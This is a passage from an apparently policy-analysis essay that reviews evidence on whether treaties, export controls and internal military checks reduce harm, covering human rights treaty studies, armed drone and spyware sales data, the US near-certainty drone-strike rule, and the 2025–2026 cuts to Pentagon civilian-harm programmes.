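Reciprocity does little to enforce human rights treaties, because a government's own citizens have no army to retaliate with. Chilton notes that Morrow's theory has trouble explaining such treaties. They are a closer parallel to rules on AI surveillance at home than to rules on AI targeting abroad.

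Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, asked whether such treaties change the most repressive governments. Their data cover 182 states from 1976 to 2003 and two treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the Convention against Torture. They scored each state every year on a scale from 1 (political imprisonment and torture are rare) to 5 (terror reaches the whole population). A state counted as repressive if it scored 3 or higher when it ratified. Repressive governments were as likely to join as others.

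The study then looked for changes in the repressive states' conduct at every interval from one to fifteen years after ratification, controlling for income, trade, population, democracy, the age of the regime, war and civil war. Neither treaty had a detectable effect at any interval. The most violent governments had about a 50 per cent chance of improving by at least one step, whether they had joined or not. An additional protocol that lets victims complain to a UN committee also made no detectable difference. Across all states, the covenant worked better in democracies and in countries with many non-governmental organisations, but neither condition reliably helped among the states that were repressive when they joined.

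Failing to detect an effect does not prove that none exists. The standard errors imply that one year after a repressive state joined the torture convention, its odds of a worse score could have been from 38 per cent lower to 56 per cent higher than if it had stayed out. The paper acknowledges that the treaties may have kept some governments from becoming worse. Its results also do not establish whether the treaties were weak or whether the abusive governments most open to reform had stayed out.

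The scores may have become stricter over time. They come from annual reports by Amnesty International, and an alternative set comes from the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that such monitors now search more widely and count more acts as abuse, so a government that behaves no worse than before gets a worse score. After correcting for this, he found that respect for human rights had improved over the decades and that states in the torture convention had better records. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had allowed for differences between years, which removes some of this effect. Fariss's correction does not settle whether the convention improved states' records or whether states with better records were more likely to join.

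Researchers who study individual countries tend to be more optimistic. In *Seeing Double* (2009), Hafner-Burton and Ron compare case studies with statistical research and find that the choice of method affects the conclusions. Many of the hopeful cases come from Latin America, where local activists passed evidence of abuses to groups abroad, which then pressed the media and governments in rich countries to act. The political scientist Kathryn Sikkink documented successes in Argentina, Uruguay and elsewhere, and a failure in Guatemala. The tactic worked best when parts of the US government were receptive. As in Prorok and Appel's wars, the pressure came from outside. Researchers can trace it from activists to newspapers to ministers in a case study, but not in yearly scores. Case studies can also mislead, because scholars who want to show that norms matter have a reason to pick countries where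 they did.

### Few wars and coarse records

The war data contain fewer independent observations than records. If five states fight four others, they form twenty pairs, which yield forty records on each subject and 360 on all nine. All of these records come from one war, so anything that made it unusually brutal affects every one of them. The two sides' conduct is not independent either. If both mistreat prisoners, each may be retaliating against the other, or something else, such as a food shortage, may be causing both to do so. Morrow studied which side broke a rule first, and when, to distinguish these explanations.

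A state's average score hides differences within it, such as those between a unit with a careful commander and one with a brutal commander. For coalitions under one country's command, such as the one that fought Iraq in 1991, Valentino and colleagues recorded only the leading state's treaty commitments and political system. Neither dataset has information on whether a legal adviser changed what one headquarters did.

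A more serious problem is that Morrow's data end with the Gulf War, so they mostly show how states behaved under treaties but without the legal review whose effect is in question. They also leave out civil wars, which are now more common than wars between states.

Researchers also cannot easily repeat the comparison, because almost no state remains outside the main treaty. Wallace, in *Regulating Conflict* (2012), notes that by 2000 only the Marshall Islands and Nauru had not ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and both have since done so. Wallace also found that states with a history of war took longer to ratify, whether they had won or lost. That complicates the selection effect, since some of the governments that joined promptly may have expected never to need the rules. It also suggests that the states most affected by a new treaty on military AI may be the slowest to join.

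### Democracy as a stand-in for internal accountability

None of these studies measures internal accountability. The closest measure in most of them is regime type, usually scored from −10 for the most autocratic states to +10 for the most democratic. According to Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, the score reflects how competitive and open the selection of a chief executive is, what institutions limit the executive's decisions, and how competitive and regulated political participation is. It does not cover military lawyers, investigations or discipline. The item on limits to executive power is the most relevant, but it mostly captures checks by parliaments and courts, which are external enforcement. So when democracies comply better after ratifying, the score cannot show whether their lawyers or their voters are the reason.

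The score also predicts abuse poorly. Hafner-Burton and Ron compared two common measures of democracy with two measures of how far states respect people's physical safety. The strongest correlation was 0.52, which leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. They name Turkey, India, Israel and Brazil as countries that were both democratic and abusive. In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's sample of states that were repressive when they ratified, a fifth were democracies.

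Ratification is no better as a measure of internal checks. The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to review new weapons, but its armed forces review theirs. A study that sorted states by ratification would still class it as unbound. Sorting by regime type would class it as constrained, but would give it the same score before and after the Pentagon lost most of its civilian-protection staff.

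## Sales data on armed drones and spyware

Arms trade researchers also sort countries by regime type, with the same drawbacks. But they record what each government bought and from whom, so their data are directly relevant to displacement, the claim that when a careful seller refuses, buyers go to a less careful one. Armed drones are the usual example, because the United States sold very few while China, and later Turkey, sold them widely.

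### A missile rule applied to drones

The American limits rested on the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its members, now 35, informally agree on export guidelines and apply them through their own laws. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes two categories of goods. Category I includes any drone, armed or not, that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such sales and allow them only on "rare occasions". They have more freedom to export the less sensitive goods in Category II, which include smaller drones.

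Drones fell under a missile rule because those of 1987 resembled missiles more than aircraft. Most were built for short surveillance flights or one-way missions in missile tests. The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American armed drone, stays up for many hours and returns to base, but the United States classed it with missiles until 2020. This history comes from Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a version of a Foreign Affairs article by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann (2020).

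The regime's guidelines tell governments to weigh factors such as a buyer's missile programme and the risk that goods will reach terrorists, but not how the buyer treats civilians. They therefore held back sales to democratic allies as well as repressive governments. The United States set separate conditions on conduct in a 2015 policy, which required buyers to obey humanitarian and human rights law and barred them from using the drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own people. American law also forbids buyers to pass the weapons on without permission, and the United States can withhold spare parts and ammunition from those who break its terms. Even France at one point needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers.

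### Who bought armed drones, and from whom

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, tested which traits made countries more likely to seek or obtain armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Up to 2010, regime type had no significant effect. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to seek and to obtain them, which the study attributes to China's entry into the export market. Security threats such as terrorism also mattered, and governments that wanted more international status were more likely to seek armed drones.

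The counts behind this are small. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China. Nine of the 11 were non-democracies in the year they first acquired the drones. Over the same period, the United States exported armed drones only to France. According to Al Majalla, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them. Because only three countries had armed drones before 2011, the earlier period offers little data for detecting an effect of regime type, which may explain some of the contrast between the two periods.

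Those data stop just before Turkey's rise as a drone supplier. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, identified 633 transfers of military drones of all sizes between 1995 and September 2023 in its *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024). Chinese sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey was the largest supplier. All six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 chose the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone. CNAS also counts 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries by China, Turkey and the United States since 2018. By its percentages, Turkey made about 45 of those sales, China about 18 and the United States about 6.

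*Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the magazine Military Africa's dataset of 234 drone purchases by 34 African countries since 1980. More than half of the 1,959 aircraft arrived from 2020 onwards. China supplied 587 of the total, Turkey 291 and the United States 247, though only 29 of the American drones came after 2020. Ethiopia bought 136 drones of 21 types from China, Turkey, Iran, Russia and Serbia, many of them during its war in Tigray. Nine African countries now make their own drones.

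Which country sells the most drones depends on what researchers count. Israel and the United States are the leading drone sellers in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) arms-transfer database, which includes unarmed drones.

| Dataset | What it counts | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and colleagues | Countries that first obtained armed drones, 2011–2019 | China supplied 11 of 18 |
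| CNAS | Armed drone sales by three sellers, 2018–2023 | Turkey 65%, China 26%, United States 8% |
| SIPRI | Transfers of military drones, armed or not, 2001–2023 | Israel 34%, United States 28%, Turkey 14%, China 13% |
| Small Wars Journal | Individual drones bought by African states, 1980–2026 | China 30%, Israel 17%, Turkey 15%, United States 13% |

Counting sales gives a purchase of two drones the same weight as a purchase of fifty, and counting aircraft gives a small surveillance drone the same weight as a large armed one. Neither count measures how much harm a supplier makes possible.

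### Did American restraint send buyers to China and Turkey?

Many American analysts think other countries gained drone sales because the United States restricted its own exports. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank that works on the Middle East, wrote that the United States had "tied its hands behind its back" and that China and Turkey, having "no such scruples", had filled the gap. CNAS also blames the competition on American adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Proving this would require knowing which governments asked for American drones, were turned down and bought elsewhere for that reason, but none of these datasets records refusals.

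Horowitz and colleagues support part of the argument. They find that China's entry into the market made armed drones easier to get, mostly for non-democracies. Those buyers had an obvious reason to prefer China. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, described it as an advantage that China does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". But China also had domestic reasons to sell. Fiala's *China's Drone Diplomacy* calls the country a "supplier of last resort", which fits the idea that buyers turned to China after being refused elsewhere, but it begins its explanation with a domestic industrial strategy that favoured unmanned aircraft and gave state-owned arms firms a niche abroad. Those firms would probably have looked for foreign customers even if Washington had sold more freely.

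Turkey fits the argument less well. It overtook China, which also asked buyers few questions, so a difference in scruples can't explain why buyers switched. CNAS points to Turkey's short delivery times and the TB2's good press in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Price probably mattered too. CNAS describes Chinese, Turkish and Iranian drones as low-cost, but governments rarely publish what they paid, and the price often includes training, munitions and political favours. Turkey is itself a member of the MTCR. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold, so an American company could have sold a similar drone without facing the MTCR's presumption of denial.

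Washington relaxed its rule in July 2020, when the Trump administration moved certain drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, into Category II. The Biden administration kept the change. If the rule had been the main obstacle, American sales should have risen. But CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years, and the African figures show the American share shrinking. Small Wars Journal attributes the African decline to "tighter export controls and political constraints", though Washington had just loosened the best-known control.

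This could have two explanations. Obstacles other than the MTCR may have mattered more, such as Congress, the case-by-case review or the conditions on use. The Trump administration told Congress in 2020 that it had approved armed drones for the United Arab Emirates, but in September 2025 Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* still listed the Emirates among the countries to which a new policy would make sales possible. Or the change may have come too late, after buyers had trained their crews on Turkish and Chinese aircraft. In that case, restraint did help rivals get established, and its effect outlasted the rule.

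The September 2025 policy goes further by having the State Department review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter jets. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu 2025) cites a Reuters report that this would allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. The Saudis had bought Chinese armed drones years earlier, and their continued demand for so many American ones suggests that the Chinese aircraft had been a partial substitute. An official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* counts the change among several "modest efforts" and calls for more radical reform.

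By 2026 the makers of the MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, had signed deals worth $12 billion, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. In August the Commerce Department eased its separate controls on commercial drones, raising the flight time at which national security controls apply to some of them from 30 minutes to three hours. It kept the controls on military users (Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026)). If buyers now leave Turkey and China for American suppliers, that will strengthen the case that the old rule had been limiting American sales. If American suppliers instead sell to new customers while Turkish and Chinese exports continue, the result would be more armed drones.

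### Harm after the sale

Displacement matters only if the substitute does harm. From 2009 to 2018 the great majority of people killed by drones died in American operations, so the main user was also one of the more constrained. By 2021 the American share of these deaths had fallen to 16 per cent. Forty states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and the number of armed groups that had launched a drone attack rose from 6 to 91. These figures appear in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) and come from an analysis of ACLED, a project that records armed conflict around the world.

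The article argues that drones make civil wars more likely, because cheap commercial models give rebels a kind of air force. It also argues that drones draw in outside powers, who can intervene without risking pilots, and prolong wars, because constant surveillance ruins surprise attacks and leaves both sides stuck. Iran and Egypt supplied Sudan's army with drones, while the United Arab Emirates supplied the rival Rapid Support Forces with Chinese ones, though the Emirates deny this. The article says drones have arguably prolonged that war by letting a force without aircraft compete with one that had them. In Ethiopia, it says, cheap drones have arguably added thousands of civilian casualties and made the government less willing to negotiate.

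This argument rests on cases, and its important claims are qualified with "arguably". It includes a counterexample, Azerbaijan, which used Turkish drones to win quickly in Nagorno-Karabakh because Armenia's air defences could not cope with them. The argument also extends to drones that no rule on large armed aircraft would cover, such as those that rebels in Myanmar build in a cave from 3-D printed parts and scavenged Chinese commercial drones.

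Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, studied eighteen countries over eighteen years and found that armed drone programmes were associated with significantly less terrorism. One of their methods compares each country with itself over time and adjusts for trends that affect all countries, which removes fixed differences between, say, Nigeria and Britain. It can't fully account for timing, since a government may buy drones when attacks are at their worst, and attacks might then have fallen anyway. Terrorism could also fall while the strikes themselves kill more civilians.

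Measuring the effect of displacement would require comparing the harm done with a Chinese or Turkish drone to the harm the same buyer would have done with an American one, and nobody has published that comparison. In Sudan, drones reached the fighting through third countries, which is one reason the harm might be greater with a Chinese or Turkish drone. American law requires permission for such transfers of American drones, but the rule helps only if Washington is willing to punish a valuable customer for breaking it.

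### Which governments bought phone-hacking tools

Autocracies' lead in the spyware market is smaller than in the drone market. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Feldstein and Kot (2023) counted 74 governments that contracted with commercial firms for spyware between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Feldstein and Kot conclude that autocracies are "much likelier" to buy.

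The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which uses the same four categories of regime as the inventory, counted 89 autocracies and 90 democracies in 2022. By that count, 49 per cent of autocracies and 33 per cent of democracies had bought the tools, so autocracies were about one and a half times as likely to buy them. For armed drones, the ratio was more than eight to one. The percentages are approximate because some countries changed type during the twelve years.

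The spyware figures also depend on which purchases were discovered. Fourteen additional democratic buyers would close the gap almost exactly, and that many could plausibly have gone undetected because purchases are often secret. Three companies appear most often in the inventory: NSO Group of Israel, FinFisher of Germany and Hacking Team of Italy. They were market leaders, but journalists also studied them most closely, and a 400-gigabyte leak in 2015 exposed Hacking Team's customer invoices. A country that bought from an obscure firm is less likely to appear in the inventory.

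The inventory also combines spyware with digital forensics, equipment that extracts the contents of a phone the police have already seized. Forensic tools are intrusive, but governments cannot use them to follow an exile across a border. The inventory counts governments rather than agencies, so the United States appears once although more than 2,000 of its law enforcement agencies have bought forensic tools. Governments of both kinds have used these tools against journalists and opponents, but the inventory records only purchases, so it does not show how often.

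Autocracies got their armed drones mainly from China, which set few conditions, but they got their spyware mainly from companies in democracies. Of the 74 governments, 56 bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it, with Italy and Germany a distant second and third. Israel's defence ministry must license such exports, so the state could have refused many of these sales. It did refuse some, though not always to protect human rights. It blocked Ukraine from buying Pegasus, NSO's spyware, and stopped Estonia from using it against Russian targets, reportedly because it feared a confrontation with Russia.

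### Vendors and investors after sanctions

The first edition of *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, mapped 435 entities in the spyware market across 42 countries up to 2023. They included 49 vendors, their suppliers and investors, and named individuals. Of the entities, 43.9 per cent were in the cluster around Israeli vendors, 13.6 per cent in the Italian cluster and 7.8 per cent in the Indian cluster. Founders often start several firms, and the firms change their names and move between countries.

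The United States began pressing the vendors in earnest in November 2021, when the Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli firm, Candiru, on its Entity List, so exporting American technology to them requires a special licence. It added four companies of the Intellexa group, which sells the Predator spyware, in 2023. The State Department announced visa bans for people in the spyware trade in February 2024, and the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, one associate and five companies the next month. Israel also tightened its rules in November 2021, when the defence ministry cut the list of countries to which its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

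The measures hurt individual firms. Feldstein and Kot describe NSO as close to bankruptcy after the listing. FinFisher had already closed by March 2022, following raids by the German authorities, and Hacking Team never recovered from its leak. The inventory records governments switching from FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Candiru and Cytrox, which developed Predator. Egyptian operators used Pegasus and Predator on one politician's phone at the same time, so some of these governments may have been adding a vendor rather than replacing one.

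It is harder to say whether the whole market shrank. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), the second edition of the map, covers 561 entities in 46 countries and concludes that the market is growing. Only four of the 130 entities it added were vendors, and 43 began in 2024. Much of the increase came from a wider search that turned up older companies. The map also lists companies as active when there was no evidence of either activity in 2024 or closure, so a firm that sanctions had put out of business without leaving evidence would still be counted.

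American investment in spyware firms ran contrary to American policy. The number of American investors in the sample rose from 11 to 31 in a year, ahead of Israel with 26 and Italy with 12 (The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*). In early 2025 an American company was able to invest in Candiru, more than three years after Washington had put the firm on the Entity List, because the list restricts exports to a company, not ownership of it. Graham and colleagues regard this as a contradiction that undermines the sanctions. An article on Lawfare instead welcomes the investment as a chance for Washington to exert more control over the industry. Such control would be a form of supplier conditions, and it depends on American officials wanting to use the investment that way.

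Middlemen make all of these counts less certain. Graham and colleagues identified ten resellers in Mexico alone that sold Pegasus to government buyers, under contracts that seem to have disguised both the product and its maker. A 2026 brief in the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* series, based on interviews with people in the trade, found that brokers and resellers sell across borders to buyers whom a vendor could not supply directly. They also raise prices, which keeps some customers out.

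### A sale through Cyprus

In most of these cases the refused sale went to another country's company. Spyware firms can avoid losing the sale by moving their export paperwork to another country. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's inquiry into spyware, said that each time Israel tightened its licensing, several companies moved their export departments to Europe, above all to Cyprus. European rules did little to stop them. Between 2015 and 2017 EU governments approved at least 317 exports of surveillance technology and rejected 14. By 2019 they had become stricter, refusing 81 licences for listed items and granting 44, though the two sets of figures may not cover the same goods.

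Bangladesh was not on Israel's list of approved destinations. According to a Haaretz report cited by Feldstein and Kot, Dilian got around this by setting up a subsidiary in Cyprus, and his firm Passitora sold equipment for intercepting mobile phones to the Bangladeshi agency that monitors communications. The company later trained the agency's staff in Greece. The agency has allegedly listened in on opposition politicians, protesters and ordinary citizens.

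Under the theory, a refusal lowers harm only if f × q × k is below 1. Bangladesh found another supplier, so f, the share of buyers who find a substitute, is 1. The other terms are unknown. The amount of use compared with a direct sale, q, depends on how long the refusal delayed Bangladesh, and no source gives the date when it first looked for such equipment. If the delay was two years out of five, q would be 0.6, and the refusal would have reduced harm only if k, the damage per use compared with a direct sale, was below 1.67. If there was no delay, the refusal reduced harm only if each use did less damage than it would have after a direct sale.

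There is also no measure of k, the harm per use. The equipment came from the same businessman, so it was probably about as good as what he would have sold from Israel. Feldstein and Kot hope for a different case, in which governments have to make do with cruder tools from small firms. Israeli officials would have lost whatever chance they had to attach conditions or revoke the licence. Israel may not have refused anything, since a company that knows a country is off the list may never apply.

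The condition must also include the harm done by customers the seller supplies after relocating. Dilian later moved the subsidiary to Greece. The European Parliament's inquiry concluded that the Greek government had facilitated exports of Predator, and that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a militia that also obtained Chinese drones, had abused it. Israel might have refused that sale, or the spyware might have reached Sudan by another route.

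## Before-and-after studies of rules inside the US military

Sales records show who obtained a drone or a phone-hacking tool, but not whether any rule restrained the people who used it. Researchers can study that by comparing a single force before and after its rules change. Around 2011 the Obama administration tightened the approval of drone strikes in Pakistan, and from February 2025 the second Trump administration dismantled much of the Pentagon's work on protecting civilians. Researchers have had years to study the first change. Evidence on the second includes casualty counts, an inspector general's report and a good deal of journalism, but so far little statistical work.

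### How the near-certainty rule changed a drone strike

*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) divides the decision to strike into an intelligence stage and an approval stage. Analysts first judge how much a suspect matters to a terrorist group. An intelligence officer then confirms where the suspect is, estimates what his death would achieve and puts the case to a commander. Drone operators, who have often watched the target for a long time, can add their view but rarely object. The approval stage adds the damage estimate and legal advice that a strike cell also uses. The lawyer checks the strike against a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, which political leaders can raise or lower.

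Under George W. Bush the standard was "reasonable certainty", which tolerated some civilian deaths. It also allowed "signature strikes" on unidentified people who behaved like militants, such as a group of young men doing jumping jacks in what looked like a training camp. Obama's rule allowed strikes outside declared war zones only if the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans and capture was infeasible. Commanders also needed near certainty that they had identified the right person and that no civilian would die.

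Under the new conditions, intelligence officers had to establish who the target was, so suspicious behaviour was no longer enough. Commanders paid more attention to the damage forecast because the rule allowed almost no expected civilian deaths. Lawyers had more conditions to check, and policy officials now made the final decision.

These were nearly all internal checks. Raman and colleagues quote the historian Samuel Moyn, who saw them as "little more than self-regulation". But some of the pressure for them came from outside. Obama said in interviews that criticism from groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International probably kept officials "on their toes", even when he thought it was unfair.

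### What happened to civilian deaths in Pakistan

Raman and colleagues studied US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2002 to 2019, using records that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, compiled from news reports and official statements. For each strike they took the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates of civilian deaths, and added these up by month. The strikes killed an average of 11.9 civilians a month before July 2011 and 1.7 a month from then on. Combatants' share of the dead rose from 69 to 95 per cent.

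Part of the fall in civilian deaths came from a drop in strikes, from 5.2 to 3.2 a month. But if strikes had remained as deadly as before, that drop would have lowered deaths only to about 7.3 a month. Deaths per strike also fell by roughly three-quarters, from 2.3 to 0.5. The earlier average is somewhat inflated because a single data point from October 2006 accounts for 81 of the 607 civilian deaths before the cutoff.

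Averages can't separate the effect of a rule from an improvement that was already under way, so the researchers used a method called regression discontinuity in time. They fitted one trend line to the months before July 2011 and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. A gap suggests that something changed at about that date, because the lines would meet if deaths had been declining smoothly all along.

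They estimated a drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month, or about two per strike. The size of the drop, and how confident we can be in it, depend on how many months the analysis includes and how it handles uncertainty. In the table, p is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if nothing had really changed, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Method | 22 months either side | 48 months either side |
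|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 11.1 fewer deaths a month (p = 0.058) | 9.5 fewer (p = 0.015) |
| Corrected for bias | 12.6 fewer (p = 0.032) | 8.5 fewer (p = 0.030) |
| Corrected for bias, with a wider margin of error | 12.6 fewer (p = 0.069) | 8.5 fewer (p = 0.144) |

Every version of the estimate points to a large fall. The most conservative one, which accounts for uncertainty in the correction, misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in both windows, by more in the wide window than in the narrow one.

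### One country and an uncertain date

Nobody outside the government knows exactly when the rule took effect. Obama announced it in May 2013, but officials told the researchers that it had begun to operate 18 to 30 months earlier, which leaves a year of possible dates. The researchers chose July 2011 partly because a statistical search found the sharpest change in casualties around then. A test of a month picked because deaths fell in it will tend to find a fall, and the p-values don't allow for this. The researchers also ran the test on every month from October 2010 to May 2013 and got the strongest result close to July 2011, which helps to date the fall but doesn't show what caused it.

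The study also had no comparison country, because the researchers lacked data for Afghanistan, the obvious candidate. Anything else that changed in Pakistan in mid-2011 could therefore account for the gap. American forces killed Osama bin Laden there that May, which badly damaged relations between the two governments. By then the United States had also killed many of the most dangerous militants in the area, and those who remained may have changed their habits.

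The researchers answer some of this by testing outcomes the rule should not have affected. Neither the number of strikes nor combatants killed changed abruptly at the cutoff, and they conclude that the rule worked by making each strike more careful. But the civilian toll of individual strikes did not change abruptly either; the break appears only when they group the strikes by month. Strikes vary so much that a real break could be hard to detect one strike at a time, or the improvement may have been gradual.

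In 2014 CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy and other agencies, published an analysis that fits a gradual improvement. It found that strikes in Pakistan had become less likely to harm civilians over several years, with a sharp fall in 2013, but that about 8 per cent of those since 2011 had harmed civilians. One strike in twelve is a high failure rate for a standard of near certainty, though some of these strikes came before the rule was fully in force. CNA also said that official figures were probably too low, because it is hard to tell from the air who has died and because officials used a narrower definition of civilian than the legal one. The person who wrote the near-certainty policy also told Raman and colleagues that the US figures undercount civilian deaths.

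Better equipment is another possible explanation. In Bennett-Jones (2015), a commentary for the Bureau, a journalist points out that drones could by then stay in the air longer and fire missiles with smaller warheads. American agencies had also spent years learning about the militants. CNA's data from Afghanistan are a reason to doubt that technology alone explains the change. In 2010 and 2011, drone attacks there were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than attacks by crewed aircraft, a difference CNA attributed to planning and training rather than the aircraft.

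The near-certainty rule also applied in Yemen, which allows a rough check. Before Obama's speech, at least 54 strikes there killed between 49 and 56 civilians. Over the next 20 months, 23 strikes killed between 7 and 24. The rate was about one civilian per strike before the speech and between 0.3 and 1 after it, so it may have fallen by two-thirds or not at all. In Pakistan over the same period, 42 strikes killed at most six. Bennett-Jones attributes the difference to worse American intelligence in Yemen and to the Pentagon's special operations command having more control there, whereas the CIA led the campaign in Pakistan. The best evidence that a tighter rule saved lives therefore comes from the CIA, and the military's record under the same rule is less clear.

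Raman and colleagues also estimate that the rule averted 320 civilian casualties. They applied the casualty rates of earlier strikes to later ones. The true number is probably lower, because this method assumes that nothing except the rule reduced casualties. Still, deaths per strike fell by three-quarters in the years when officials tightened approval, so the rule probably caused some of the decline.

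### The programme that followed, and its cuts

The near-certainty rule never covered the wars in which the United States dropped most of its bombs. When it began striking Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the White House said the standard applied only outside "areas of active hostilities". Repeated strikes that killed civilians in those wars eventually led to a broader reform. In 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for more than an hour and killed 42 people, because the strike team mistook it for a Taliban target. In one week of March 2017, US operations hit a mosque and a school full of displaced families in Syria, and brought down a building in the Iraqi city of Mosul, killing about 190 people in all. In August 2021 a missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then ordered a plan called Civilian Harm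 Mitigation and Response, according to ProPublica.

The plan added people at several points in the targeting process. Before a campaign, specialists would map where civilians lived and which services they depended on, and would check the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. "Red teams" would look for reasons a proposed target might be a mistake. Afterwards, assessment cells would check whether US forces had operated at the time and place of each reported harm and decide whether they had "more likely than not" caused it. Trainers would use the findings. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the military's most secretive special operations units, ordered reviews of past errant strikes and changed his procedures as a result.

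The programme was still unfinished when the cuts began. In a May 2026 report, the DoD inspector general blamed some of the delay on the people running the programme. Fourteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified staff. The steering committee did not decide which office was responsible for each task until December 2024, two years into the plan, and it relied on progress reports that officials considered inaccurate. By February 2025, only five of the ten major commands had drafted their own policies. These findings give little support to the idea that the administration broke a mature system.

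In February 2025 the Army secretary and the Pentagon's acting policy chief proposed closing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub, or shrinking it drastically. The center was written into law, so in May the department asked Congress to repeal the provision. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of the mission is gone. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reported, citing an unpublished Pentagon document, that the center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, cut its team from ten to one and later refilled "a handful" of posts for the war with Iran. A 2024 internal department study estimated that the full plan would cost $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, and the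 Pentagon's request for 2027 appears to contain nothing, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*.

A month after taking office, Hegseth also fired the most senior judge advocates general, who led the legal service. He has called military lawyers "roadblocks". The dismissals did not remove lawyers from operations rooms, and the Pentagon publishes no figures on how often a lawyer objects to a strike, so outsiders cannot measure whether their advice changed. The most likely effect is on what subordinates think their superiors want to hear. Researchers who studied more than 200 US investigations into civilian harm describe a similar effect in Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*. A retired officer told them that the "command environment" shapes what a commander "deems worthy of inquiry".

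The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. Amnesty International USA's *Inspector General’s Report Finds Pentagon Is Violating U.S. Law* (2026), however, treats the breach as established. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied to the inspector general that the department was already complying, because it had named a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee the policy and the center to carry out specific tasks. Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of harm assessments, called the report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026) because he thought it played down the damage. The administration had dismissed the previous inspector general, and critics doubt his successor's independence.

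Deaths from US strikes rose in the first year of the cuts, but the figures are hard to interpret. Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in 52 days of strikes on Yemen in spring 2025, nearly as many as in the previous 23 years of US attacks there. In Somalia, US forces carried out 21 strikes in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. Reported deaths there rose from 189 to as many as 359, though most of the dead may have been fighters. Deaths per strike fell from nine to fewer than three while the total nearly doubled. Much of the increase in deaths came from a decision to strike more often, which targeting checks were not designed to prevent.

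### The school in Minab

The worst single case came on 28 February 2026, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The school stands a few yards from a Revolutionary Guards navy base.

Death tolls given for the strike on the school in Minab range from 156 to 182. Iranian health officials soon announced more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives a toll of at least 175. Later, more detailed counts are lower and nearly agree. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and Amnesty uses the same numbers. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old, according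 to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Even the lowest count makes the strike the deadliest US attack for civilians since 1991.

President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. The next day the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school, and only the United States is known to have used that missile in the war. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the strike "correlated" with an American one.

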